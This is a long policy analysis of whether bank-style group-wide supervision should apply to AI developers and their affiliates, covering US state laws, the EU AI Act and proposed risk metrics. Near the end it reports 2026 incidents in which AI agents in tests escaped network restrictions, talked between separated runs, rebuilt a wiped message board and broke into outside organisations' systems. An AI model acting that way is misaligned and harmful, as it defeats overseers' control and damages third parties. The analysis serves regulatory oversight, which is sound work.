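OpenAI has the clearest group-wide wording. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees the safety practices of "all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group", according to the Future of Life Institute. The committee sits above the company that trains the models, much as a consolidated supervisor looks at a bank from the level of its parent. Unlike such a supervisor, it is part of the organisation it oversees. It also has no authority over Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service.

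Microsoft's AI safety rules cover the use of models across the company as well as their training. By early 2025, more than 400 of its staff were working on responsible AI, and its review process for sensitive uses had received over 900 submissions, some of which could be escalated as far as the chief executive. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities, grew out of promises Microsoft made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A product team inside Microsoft would find it hard to avoid this system, but a newly acquired company might operate outside it for some time unless the terms of the purchase required it to join sooner.

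Ordinary company law already gives parent companies some responsibility. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to maintain systems for monitoring the risks critical to the business. For a parent whose main product depends on a subsidiary's AI model, those risks could include the model's safety. However, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes this duty as one that "requires attention without specifying conclusions". Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a board that studied a dangerous model carefully and then approved its release would probably have met it.

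Listed parent companies must also tell investors about important risks. According to the same slides, their filings made many grand claims about AI but gave little data on particular products, and Meta's 2025 discussion of AI as a risk to its business was one sentence long.

### California counts affiliates but regulates developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or started to train such a model. It defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries, which is close to the banking definition.

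Apart from defining affiliates, the Act mentions them only in its test of size. A frontier developer is "large" if "together with its affiliates" it had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version counted the developer's own revenue and set the threshold at $100 million, according to an August 2025 description by BSA, a software trade group. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the higher figure among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Two hypothetical developers, both with models above the computing threshold, show the combined effect of the higher figure and the new wording.

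| | Own revenue | Affiliates' revenue | Earlier test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent start-up | $300 million | None | Large | Not large |
| Laboratory in a conglomerate | $20 million | $80 billion | Not large | Large |

The final test stops a group from avoiding the rules by recording its AI revenue in a sister company. Bank regulators wrote their control tests for a similar reason, but those tests also bring the parent under supervision. SB 53 places no duties on the conglomerate in the second row. The conglomerate's revenue makes its laboratory a large developer, but only the laboratory must publish a framework, comply with it, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

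The penalty for a violation also falls only on the laboratory and cannot exceed $1 million. The maximum would be 5 per cent of the laboratory's annual revenue, but just over 0.001 per cent of the group's.

A parent could still come under the Act through its own conduct. A frontier developer includes a person who "initiated the training" of a model, so a parent whose staff ordered and ran the training might qualify even if a subsidiary owned the model. The Supreme Court relied on the same distinction between acting and owning in *Bestfoods*. A parent that only approved the laboratory's budget would have a good argument that it had not initiated the training.

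SB 53 can also reach a parent company less directly, through the laboratory's duty to comply with its own framework. If a laboratory promises in its framework that the parent's product teams will test every new use of a model, and they don't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty from the laboratory. The laboratory would then want a contract obliging its parent to keep the promise. But its lawyers may prefer to leave the parent out of the framework, because the laboratory would be less likely to breach a narrower promise. SB 53 requires only that the framework apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models".

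It is unclear how the Act treats a sister company. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The Act defines "deploy" as making the model available to a "third party", but does not define "third party". If Cursor is a third party, xAI would have to publish its report by the time it supplies Cursor with a new Grok model above the threshold. If Cursor is not, its work with the model looks like internal use, and xAI should include any assessment of that use in its summaries to the state. Either reading gives some protection, but an uncooperative developer could try to avoid both duties by treating its sister as an insider when it decides whether to publish a report and as an outsider when it writes the summaries.

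Whistleblower protection has a similar limit. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to the authorities. A risk officer employed by the parent company may know just as much about the model but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down copies and modified versions of their models. A cloud company that owned part of a developer would have had its own duties, whether or not it controlled the developer. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found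 no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### New York and Illinois look further up the chain

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally identified large developers by how much they had spent on computing. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's revenue test and its definition of an affiliate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also adopts both.

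Both acts, unlike California's, define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A parent that buys the chips, a sister company that runs the data centre and a laboratory that designs the training could therefore together count as one person, and so as one frontier developer. This definition is the closest that any of the three American statutes comes to a group-wide duty. Neither act is yet in force, so the definition is untested, and a court might decide that the phrase was meant for informal partnerships and not for ordinary corporate groups.

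New York can settle such questions faster than California. Its act creates an office that may make rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting requirements. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and succeeded the agency that John Heimann ran when he kept BCCI out of New York. In California, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and they will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

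New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement disclosing their owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone with at least a 5 per cent interest in the developer. If either is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 per cent. OpenAI is private but preparing to sell shares to the public. A statement filed before the sale should name both the Foundation and Microsoft. If their stakes stayed at about 26 and 27 per cent, a statement filed afterwards could omit both, even though the Foundation would still control the company.

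The disclosure rules may also not cover Anthropic's trust, because they test for the size of an interest, while the trust's power comes from electing directors. Unlike banking law, the AI statutes mostly rely on this simpler test, which suits ordinary companies better than the unusual structures of the two best-known AI laboratories.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the annual audits begin in 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work and must assess how well the developer, its employees and its contractors carry out the rules. The audit could therefore cover an affiliate that worked for the developer under contract. The act does not clearly give the auditor access to a parent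 company that set the launch date but signed no contract.

Its rule on conflicts of interest also does not cover affiliates. A developer cannot hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but two sister companies may own nothing in each other because their parent owns both. The rule would not then stop a developer from hiring its sister, though the requirement that the audit be independent probably would. An auditor with a large investment in the parent is a more realistic problem.

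### The European Union regulates the company that supplies the model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a laboratory trains a model for its sister company and the sister sells it in Europe under its own brand, the sister can be the provider. The EU definition therefore covers some affiliates that the American statutes would not, without using a control test.

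The Act also covers more models than the American statutes do. CSIS notes that the EU's computing threshold is lower and that EU authorities can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. In a group that produces one very large model and several smaller ones, more companies could have their own duties under the Act than under the American statutes.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If a laboratory trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a sister company that retrained it with 3 × 10^25 would become a provider, but one that used 1 × 10^25 would not. The threshold is the same whether or not the two companies belong to the same group. A small amount of retraining can remove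 a model's safeguards, but it would rarely exceed the threshold.

The Code of Practice explains how providers can comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter resembles the American framework requirements. Signing is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta declined to sign while xAI signed only that chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Neither the Act nor the code gives a parent company duties merely because it owns a provider.

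### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

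Among the signatories, Meta and Nvidia are parent companies, while Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet and xAI of SpaceX. This difference affects how much a board committee can do. A committee of SpaceX's board could question the people who decide how xAI's models reach X and Cursor, whereas a committee of xAI's board might learn of those decisions only after SpaceX had made them. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although both train models and run cloud services that supply other developers' models.

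The federal government's agreements to test new models before release also involve companies at different levels of their groups. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that have agreed. Google DeepMind is a laboratory within Alphabet, while Microsoft is the parent company of its group.

The accord is less demanding for parent companies than the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks, which opened them to inspection by a public agency. The accord might still have some legal effect through state law, because a developer that falsely claimed to have carried out the accord's safety measures could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

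### Situations that the current rules do not clearly cover

- **A sister company retrains the model.** Suppose a laboratory uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and its sister adds 10^25 to adapt it. The result is above the American threshold, but the sister's own computing is only a tenth of it, so the sister is probably not a frontier developer. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's reading of the act, concludes that a developer remains responsible for a model once it qualifies, which does not settle who answers for another company's version. The European test would not catch the sister either, since it used only 2.5 per cent of the original computing power. When New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that a developer reporting an incident could describe the limits of its knowledge if an "unaffiliated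 third party" had modified the model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records. That suggests she expected developers to know what their affiliates were doing, but the amended act does not include the phrase.

- **A sister company makes a smaller copy.** Engineers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment removed them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model for a phone could inherit dangerous abilities while remaining far below the computing threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

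- **The group moves its laboratory into a new subsidiary.** The new company would count as large from its first day if its affiliates had enough revenue. But if it received a finished model and had not started to train one, it might not be a frontier developer. The old company would still be one, though it might no longer have the staff or the model. New York's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) provision requires a new statement whenever ownership of the model changes, and Illinois has the same rule, so officials there should at least learn of the move. California has no such requirement.

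- **The parent overrules the laboratory.** A framework must describe how the developer reviews a model's risks before deciding to release it. If the parent orders a release before the review is complete, the laboratory may have broken its own framework and could pay the penalty. The parent would be liable only if a court treated it as a developer itself, or if New York's or Illinois's wording about persons "acting in concert" applied.

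- **An affiliate discovers an incident first.** California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it learns enough to believe that one has occurred. None of the three acts specifies whether a developer knows what its sister company knows. An engineer at a phone company in the group might see a model evading its controls on Monday, and the laboratory's deadline might not start to run until somebody told it on Friday.

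## How well does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

The comparison gives good reasons to look at an AI group as a whole but is a poor guide to measurement. In both industries, companies in a group share risks, while legal duties often apply to only one of them. But bank supervisors can measure a group's capital, and AI developers have no comparable quantity to measure.

The argument for applying consolidated supervision to AI groups has four premises:

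1. Risk in one company can harm its affiliates or come from them.
2. A group can avoid a duty on one company by moving the work to another.
3. Only someone who sees the whole group will notice either problem.
4. A supervisor can get that view and use it.

Bank failures support all the premises but the last. That one is weaker because the supervisors of Barings, AIG and Credit Suisse had authority over the whole group and still acted too late. Few AI cases have tested any of the premises, so most of the evidence for AI comes from how the technology works.

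### How risk could spread between affiliates

Companies in an AI group can share a model, the computers that run it and the staff who maintain it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how a fault might spread inside a single developer. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, might help to build new models, update existing ones or monitor the developer's computer security. Those models and the security monitoring could then be unreliable too.

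They also imagine two models that are dangerous mainly in combination. One can carry out long tasks on its own but lacks non-public information about making biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has some of that information. If a laboratory had one model and its sister company had the other, tests at each company might find nothing alarming. This resembles the case of the bank and the insurer that each lent $3 billion to the same property developer, but a supervisor can't add test results together as it could add the two loans.

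Other companies in the group can also harm the developer. If the parent secures the group's network badly, an intruder may steal the developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let others run a copy of the model. All these examples are technically plausible but hypothetical, whereas Barings and AIG actually lost money through their subsidiaries.

### The case for regulating the company

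Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for entity-based regulation of AI. They want rules to apply to companies that spend heavily on frontier research, because they think the usual alternatives, regulating particular models or uses, will miss many of the risks.

Rules about models are usually based on the computing power used in training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard questions when it had more computing power and time to answer them. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure, because a regulator has to decide whether to count, for example, failed runs or the production of artificial training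 data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some counting rules would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

A law could refer to dangerous capabilities directly, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them. Rules about how AI is used have a different weakness, which is that users can seldom detect a flaw that arose in training. Such rules can also cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

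The comparison with banking concerns how products become dangerous. A medicine does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A widely used AI model is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on whether the developer keeps monitoring it, repairs its safeguards and protects it from theft. Regulating the company also covers risks that are not tied to a particular model, such as a failure to vet staff or to guard a valuable algorithm.

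Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. A group that spent $1.8 billion could try to stay below this threshold by assigning $600 million to each of three subsidiaries. They reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can pierce the corporate veil or pool the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy, labour law can treat related businesses as one employer, and banking law has common-control tests. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

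This handles coverage well, and California has since adopted something similar by counting affiliates' revenue. But their sample wording refers only to an "individual or entity" that spends the money, so a legislature would have to add a control test. Adding up the group's spending also doesn't settle which company must test the model or whether a regulator may question the parent. Courts usually pierce the corporate veil or pool assets after something has gone wrong, but a supervisor needs access beforehand.

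Outside AI, companies do move work to avoid rules. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how spyware vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. Frontier developers might find it harder to move work because they depend on huge data centres and a small number of specialists, though moving the legal ownership of a model would be much easier than moving its training.

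Ball and Ramakrishnan are tentative about their proposal and take no position on what covered companies should have to do. They also admit that they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous capabilities became cheap and companies far below the spending threshold could cause great harm.

### Should duties follow the model?

The rival view is that the law should attach duties to the model, whoever holds it. In their comments for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that the special risks come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They prefer thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

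Supporters of training-compute thresholds accept that a model can perform better when it spends longer on an answer, as o1 showed. But for any fixed amount of computing power spent on the answer, a model with more training tends to perform better, so training compute remains a useful first filter. They also think such a threshold is hard to evade, because a group can quickly divide its spending among subsidiaries without changing how many operations went into a model. They would add tests of capability, which are closer to the real risk, and insist that regulators update the thresholds regularly.

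Attaching the duty to the model also helps when the model leaves the group. Suppose a laboratory gives a copy of its model to a sister company, which the parent then sells. A supervisor whose authority depends on common control would lose authority over that copy once the sale went through, while a duty attached to the model would bind the new owner. Copies that differ from the original are harder to deal with. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that rules meant to prevent particular risks may have to cover derivatives and distilled versions, while one set of paperwork could serve for several similar models.

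A duty attached to the model would not cover a parent company that never holds the model. If the parent's chief executive orders a launch before the laboratory has finished its tests, the decision is dangerous even though the weights never leave the laboratory. So it makes sense to apply the duty to keep weights secure to whoever holds them, and the duty to review a launch to whoever sets its date.

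The two sides hold similar views on this. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be reasonable to use a model's size to decide whether the law covers its developer, and then to regulate the developer's activities as a whole. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes something similar. Its rules would cover any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and regulators could also designate newcomers "plainly structured to evade the rules".

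### Does anyone need to see the whole group?

Outsiders can discover some AI risks without access to the group. If a sister company puts a flawed model into a public phone assistant, independent researchers can test the assistant. Banking offers fewer such opportunities, because customers cannot detect a bank's bad loans by using its services.

Use inside the company is much harder to see. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American and European rules focus on systems released to outside users. High-stakes uses can occur before release, for example when a company automates research with its own models, and unclear rules about scope may let those systems escape oversight.

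A supervisor responsible for only the laboratory could examine the laboratory's internal use. It would need wider access only to learn what the sister companies did with their copies or why the parent overruled a safety team. The case for supervising the whole group is therefore strong for private uses and decisions but weaker for products that anyone can buy.

### What supervision would add

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision as giving officials access to information that a company does not publish and discretion over how to act on it. Both features come from banking. Wills thinks they suit AI because nobody yet knows which risks will prove serious, so a detailed rulebook might restrict the wrong things.

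Under his proposal, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would read documents, observe meetings and ask about models the public had not yet heard of. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or in extreme cases revoke a licence.

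Wills acknowledges that supervisors may come to favour the companies they watch, especially if those companies could later hire them at much higher salaries. They may also act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or attract hackers who want the secrets they hold. The article behind his post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only if no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed.

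Wills concludes that frontier developers meet this test, but his argument does not automatically extend to their affiliates. A sister company that runs the developer's computers might meet it, because the developer's own records may not show who can access the model's weights, but a sister company that uses the model to answer customers' emails probably would not.

AI developers may also need continuous supervision. Safety tests tend to cluster around the release of a new model, but some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, while a developer is using its most advanced system for its own research. An inspector who came once a year could miss them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Only a few American companies work at the AI frontier, so a government could afford something similar. As in banking, the teams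 would mostly check how a company managed its risks, and would examine the underlying evidence when they had doubts.

Permanent supervisory teams learn how a company works in practice, but they also become used to its way of thinking. They depend on its employees to choose and summarise documents, because no outsider could read everything. This dependence would probably be worse in a large technology group, where the relevant records are scattered among those of unrelated businesses.

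Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton School professors, argued in the Wall Street Journal in May that bank supervision was the best model for overseeing the most advanced AI laboratories. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a polemical post on a personal blog, objects that examiners missed the problems at the banks that failed in 2023 and that the government cannot keep secrets from Chinese spies. Both objections have some merit. Supervisors were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, and Wills himself lists the security risk.

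Officials would also need to understand what they saw. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, the agency that ran the failed programme for investment banks. Thomas, who recounts the report, supports an industry body under government supervision but thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. If supervisors could not hire such people, they might struggle to understand AI models, as the savings-bank examiners did with AIG's swaps.

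### AI has no equivalent of capital

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) tries to find an AI counterpart to bank capital requirements. Macro-prudential policy deals with risks that build up across the financial system, not only inside one bank. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to specialists who can respond. A second part of the proposal would require stronger safeguards as measured risk increased, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. It would begin as a voluntary pilot for the systems that developers use internally.

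The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies three things:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous systems in the industry, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its autonomy is 0.5. While only a few researchers use it, its reach is 0.02 and its ECAR is 2 × 10^24. Then a sister company uses the model to help maintain the group's cloud service, which raises its reach to 0.4 and its ECAR to 4 × 10^25. The estimated danger is 20 times greater, although the model is the same. A supervisor who looked only at the laboratory's training records would miss the increase.

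The other measures concern testing. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. A thousand hours by fully independent testers would count as 200 if they could only send the model questions, and as 1,000 if they had access to its internal workings. Mehta stresses that these weights are illustrative. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. A high ECAR, few hours of testing or a low robustness score would lead to stronger controls, such as isolation from outside networks, slower deployment or more independent audits.

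None of this is as reliable for supervisors as a balance sheet. Mehta accepts that capability has no accounting identity, meaning a rule such as "assets equal debts plus capital" that lets an auditor check one figure against others. The correction for double-counted capital depends on such rules.

ECAR has no obvious way to combine two affiliates' scores. If both affiliates use the same model, adding their scores counts the training twice. Counting the model once may understate the danger if the affiliates connect it to different tools. If two models are dangerous only in combination, neither score reflects that danger.

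The closest AI equivalent to double-counted capital may be double-counted testing. A laboratory might spend 1,000 hours testing a model, and a sister company might then retrain a copy and rely on those tests. If the retraining weakened the safeguards, the old tests are little evidence of the new version's safety. A group supervisor could catch this, but the parallel is limited because one set of tests can properly cover two identical copies, while the same capital cannot absorb two separate losses. The clearest argument for consolidated supervision of banks, that it prevents double-counting of capital, therefore mostly does not apply to AI developers.

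Developers would also have reasons to manipulate the measures, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculate their risk-weighted assets. The latest Basel rules limit how much a bank can gain this way. A bank that calculates $60 billion of risk-weighted assets with its own models and $100 billion with the standard method must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, outside audits, and publishing both the developer's own score and the standard one. The tables would make scores more consistent, but a regulator could apply them perfectly and still not know whether a high score meant real danger.

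AI supervisors do not yet have even the imperfect substitutes for direct measurement that Tarullo described in banking. Mehta recognises that the proposal might appear rigorous but lack the conditions that make bank ratios useful, and wants to test the measures first through exercises and pilots.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) also draws its model from finance, but from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, rather than the Basel Committee. That model may fit AI developers better, because a supervisor can check whether a company has investigated a suspicious customer without calculating the company's capital. Much of consolidated supervision, including access to records and power over a group's structure, doesn't depend on a capital ratio either.

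Mehta lists other differences that make early action more important for AI. Investors and trading partners continually reassess a bank's risk and charge it more if they become worried, but nobody prices the danger of an AI model in this way. AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, whereas credit booms usually build over years. A central bank can lend to the banking system in a panic, but no authority has a comparable way to contain a misaligned model that has spread.

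### AI developers get no deposit insurance

Banks get deposit insurance in return for supervision, and insuring the deposits gives the government a direct financial reason to examine the banks. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, describes supervision as a system in which public and private parties manage financial risk together, but the public side cannot give up control of the risk that remains. Ford agreed to let the FDIC examine its subsidiaries because it wanted an insured bank.

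AI developers have no such insurance to lose, so a parent company has little reason to invite examiners in. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests instead that developers who volunteer for and receive certification from government-licensed private bodies should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

How well this would work depends on how much developers fear such lawsuits, and the parent would gain little unless it expected to be sued too. Deposit insurance protects the depositors of a failed bank, whereas Ball's protection might prevent someone injured by a model's user from suing the model's developer. Because developers could choose whether to join, the certifying bodies might also hesitate to make expensive demands, as the SEC's staff did with the investment banks.

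A legislature can also impose supervision without offering anything in return, as Wills and Thomas both propose. Without deposit insurance, the government lacks a bargaining tool and a ready-made legal justification. The public still has an interest in supervising AI developers, because the government would have to deal with the damage if an AI system caused a disaster, whether or not it had promised to.

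### AI risk travels through copies, access and staff

Bank regulators cap how much a bank can lend to other companies in its group, and money lent to one company is no longer available to lend to others. A similar cap, such as 10 per cent per affiliate, would make little sense for an AI model, because a laboratory can copy its model for a sister company and still have it, and a single copy may be all the sister company needs. AI risk can spread through a group in several ways, some of which would be easier for a supervisor to trace or reverse than others.

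| What moves | Can a supervisor measure it? | Can the group take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A loan | Yes, in money | Usually, if the borrower can repay |
| A copy of the model weights | It can log the copy but not put a single figure on the danger | Not with certainty |
| Access to a model on the developer's own computers | Yes, by users and requests | Yes, for future use |
| Staff who know how to build the model | Only roughly | No |

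The table suggests that supervisors should treat sharing a model's weights differently from giving access to the model. If a sister company uses the model through the laboratory's computers, the laboratory can monitor that use and cut it off. Once the sister company has the weights, the laboratory may have to rely on the company's own account of how it uses them. No banking rule reflects this difference well, although the American ban on selling bad assets to an affiliated bank comes close, because it prohibits a type of transaction instead of limiting its size.

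Many of these connections also exist between competitors. Mehta lists shared base models, training data, cloud providers and testing tools, as well as staff who move from one laboratory to another. If the same trick defeats the safeguards at two unrelated laboratories, consolidated supervision of each group will not reveal the pattern unless the supervisors share their findings. Ownership still matters because a parent can order its laboratory to hand over weights or staff, which a competitor would have to negotiate for, recruit or steal.

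### Did the 2026 incidents cross affiliate boundaries?

The best-known incidents of 2026 mostly involved the developers themselves and companies outside their groups. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises what a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reported about OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

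A supervisor that oversaw only OpenAI could have had access to all of the company's evidence, but it might not have understood that evidence any sooner. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not realise what it meant until an audit in July. An examiner reading the same logs would have needed both the skill to recognise the problem and the power to stop the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything.

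After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's testing environment and entered the systems of real organisations without permission. The weak point was at a contractor, which a control test would not have brought into Anthropic's group. A supervisor would have needed separate authority over outside suppliers, or a rule requiring Anthropic to check them.

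Meta's case is less clear. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* includes Meta among the developers whose models had reportedly hacked outside organisations, but that does not establish whether another Meta company played a part. The article is about a letter in which Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, in effect called on financial regulators to make sure that developers have adequate tests and security before they release powerful models. His proposal would make developers responsible, with no special role for their parent companies.

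Affiliates did matter in a different kind of case involving Google. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three Chinese parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to China's military, but American export controls on AI do not extend to their subsidiaries, so the sales were legal. Google said its terms forbade customers to distil its models.

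In this case, the gap was in the customers' corporate groups. To close it, the Atlantic Council recommends expanding an American export rule on affiliates and making companies throughout the sales chain disclose their owners. Under those measures, whether a company may buy a model would depend on who controls it, but nobody would be required to supervise Alphabet, Google's parent.

These cases support supervising developers and their contractors more strongly than supervising the developers' parent companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents are the best documented, are simpler groups than Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, so their incidents were less likely to involve a sister company. The public also knows about these incidents largely because the developers disclosed them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called such voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting,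 with powers to investigate and a better view of how companies use their models internally. Until regulators have that information, the lack of known incidents between affiliates is weak evidence that none have happened.

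## What would group-wide AI safety supervision require?

Group-wide supervision of AI safety would need at least seven parts: a test of which companies belong to a group, an inventory of the AI they run, a parent board that answers for the whole group, a right to examine any company in it, rules for transferring models between those companies, approval of acquisitions and restructurings, and a duty on the parent to pay for safety work. Banking law offers a model for the legal form of each part, but what each would require for AI is mostly inference, since no legislature has adopted such a regime. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from regular disclosure to the oversight that nuclear power plants face, with an operating licence for each site and continuous inspections.

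| Step | Banking power it copies | What is inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control test | American and European definitions of control | Adding up research spending and training across affiliates |
| Inventory | Group reports for a common date | Listing models, copies, computers and AI agents |
| Parent board | Duties on bank holding companies | Power to stop a launch anywhere in the group |
| Examination | Access to a holding company's subsidiaries | Access to logs, test results and running models |
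| Transfer rules | Limits on deals between a bank and its affiliates | Stricter rules for copying a model than for giving access to it |
| Approval of changes | Approval of acquisitions and group structures | Review of any deal that changes who holds a model |
| Duty to fund | The parent's duty to support its bank | Money set aside for testing, security and safe closure |

### Three companies below every threshold

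Suppose a parent company owns companies A, B and C, each of which spends $400 million a year on frontier AI research. A law that covers only companies spending more than $1 billion would miss all three, although the group spends $1.2 billion. Company A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. Company B further trains a copy with 4 × 10^25 operations, and company C adapts a second copy with 2 × 10^25.

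| | Research spending | Operations it ran | Operations behind its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $400 million | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Company B | $400 million | 4 × 10^25 | 11 × 10^25 |
| Company C | $400 million | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Group | $1.2 billion | 13 × 10^25 | Highest: 11 × 10^25 |

B's model is above the 10^26-operation threshold in the American statutes, but no single company in the group ran that many operations. It makes more sense for a regulator to count every operation in a model's history, whichever affiliate ran it, than to add up everything the group ran. The group total would include C's work, which contributed nothing to B's model, and a group that trained 50 small models could exceed the threshold without building anything powerful.

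The spending total needs a different correction, to remove payments between affiliates. Suppose $250 million of B's budget is a licence fee that it pays to A. The three budgets add up to $1.2 billion, but the group spends only $950 million, because the total counts the fee twice, once when B pays it and again when A spends it on research. Bank supervisors leave holdings between affiliates out of a group's capital to avoid the same double counting. After this correction, the group no longer meets the spending test, but B's model still meets the computing test.

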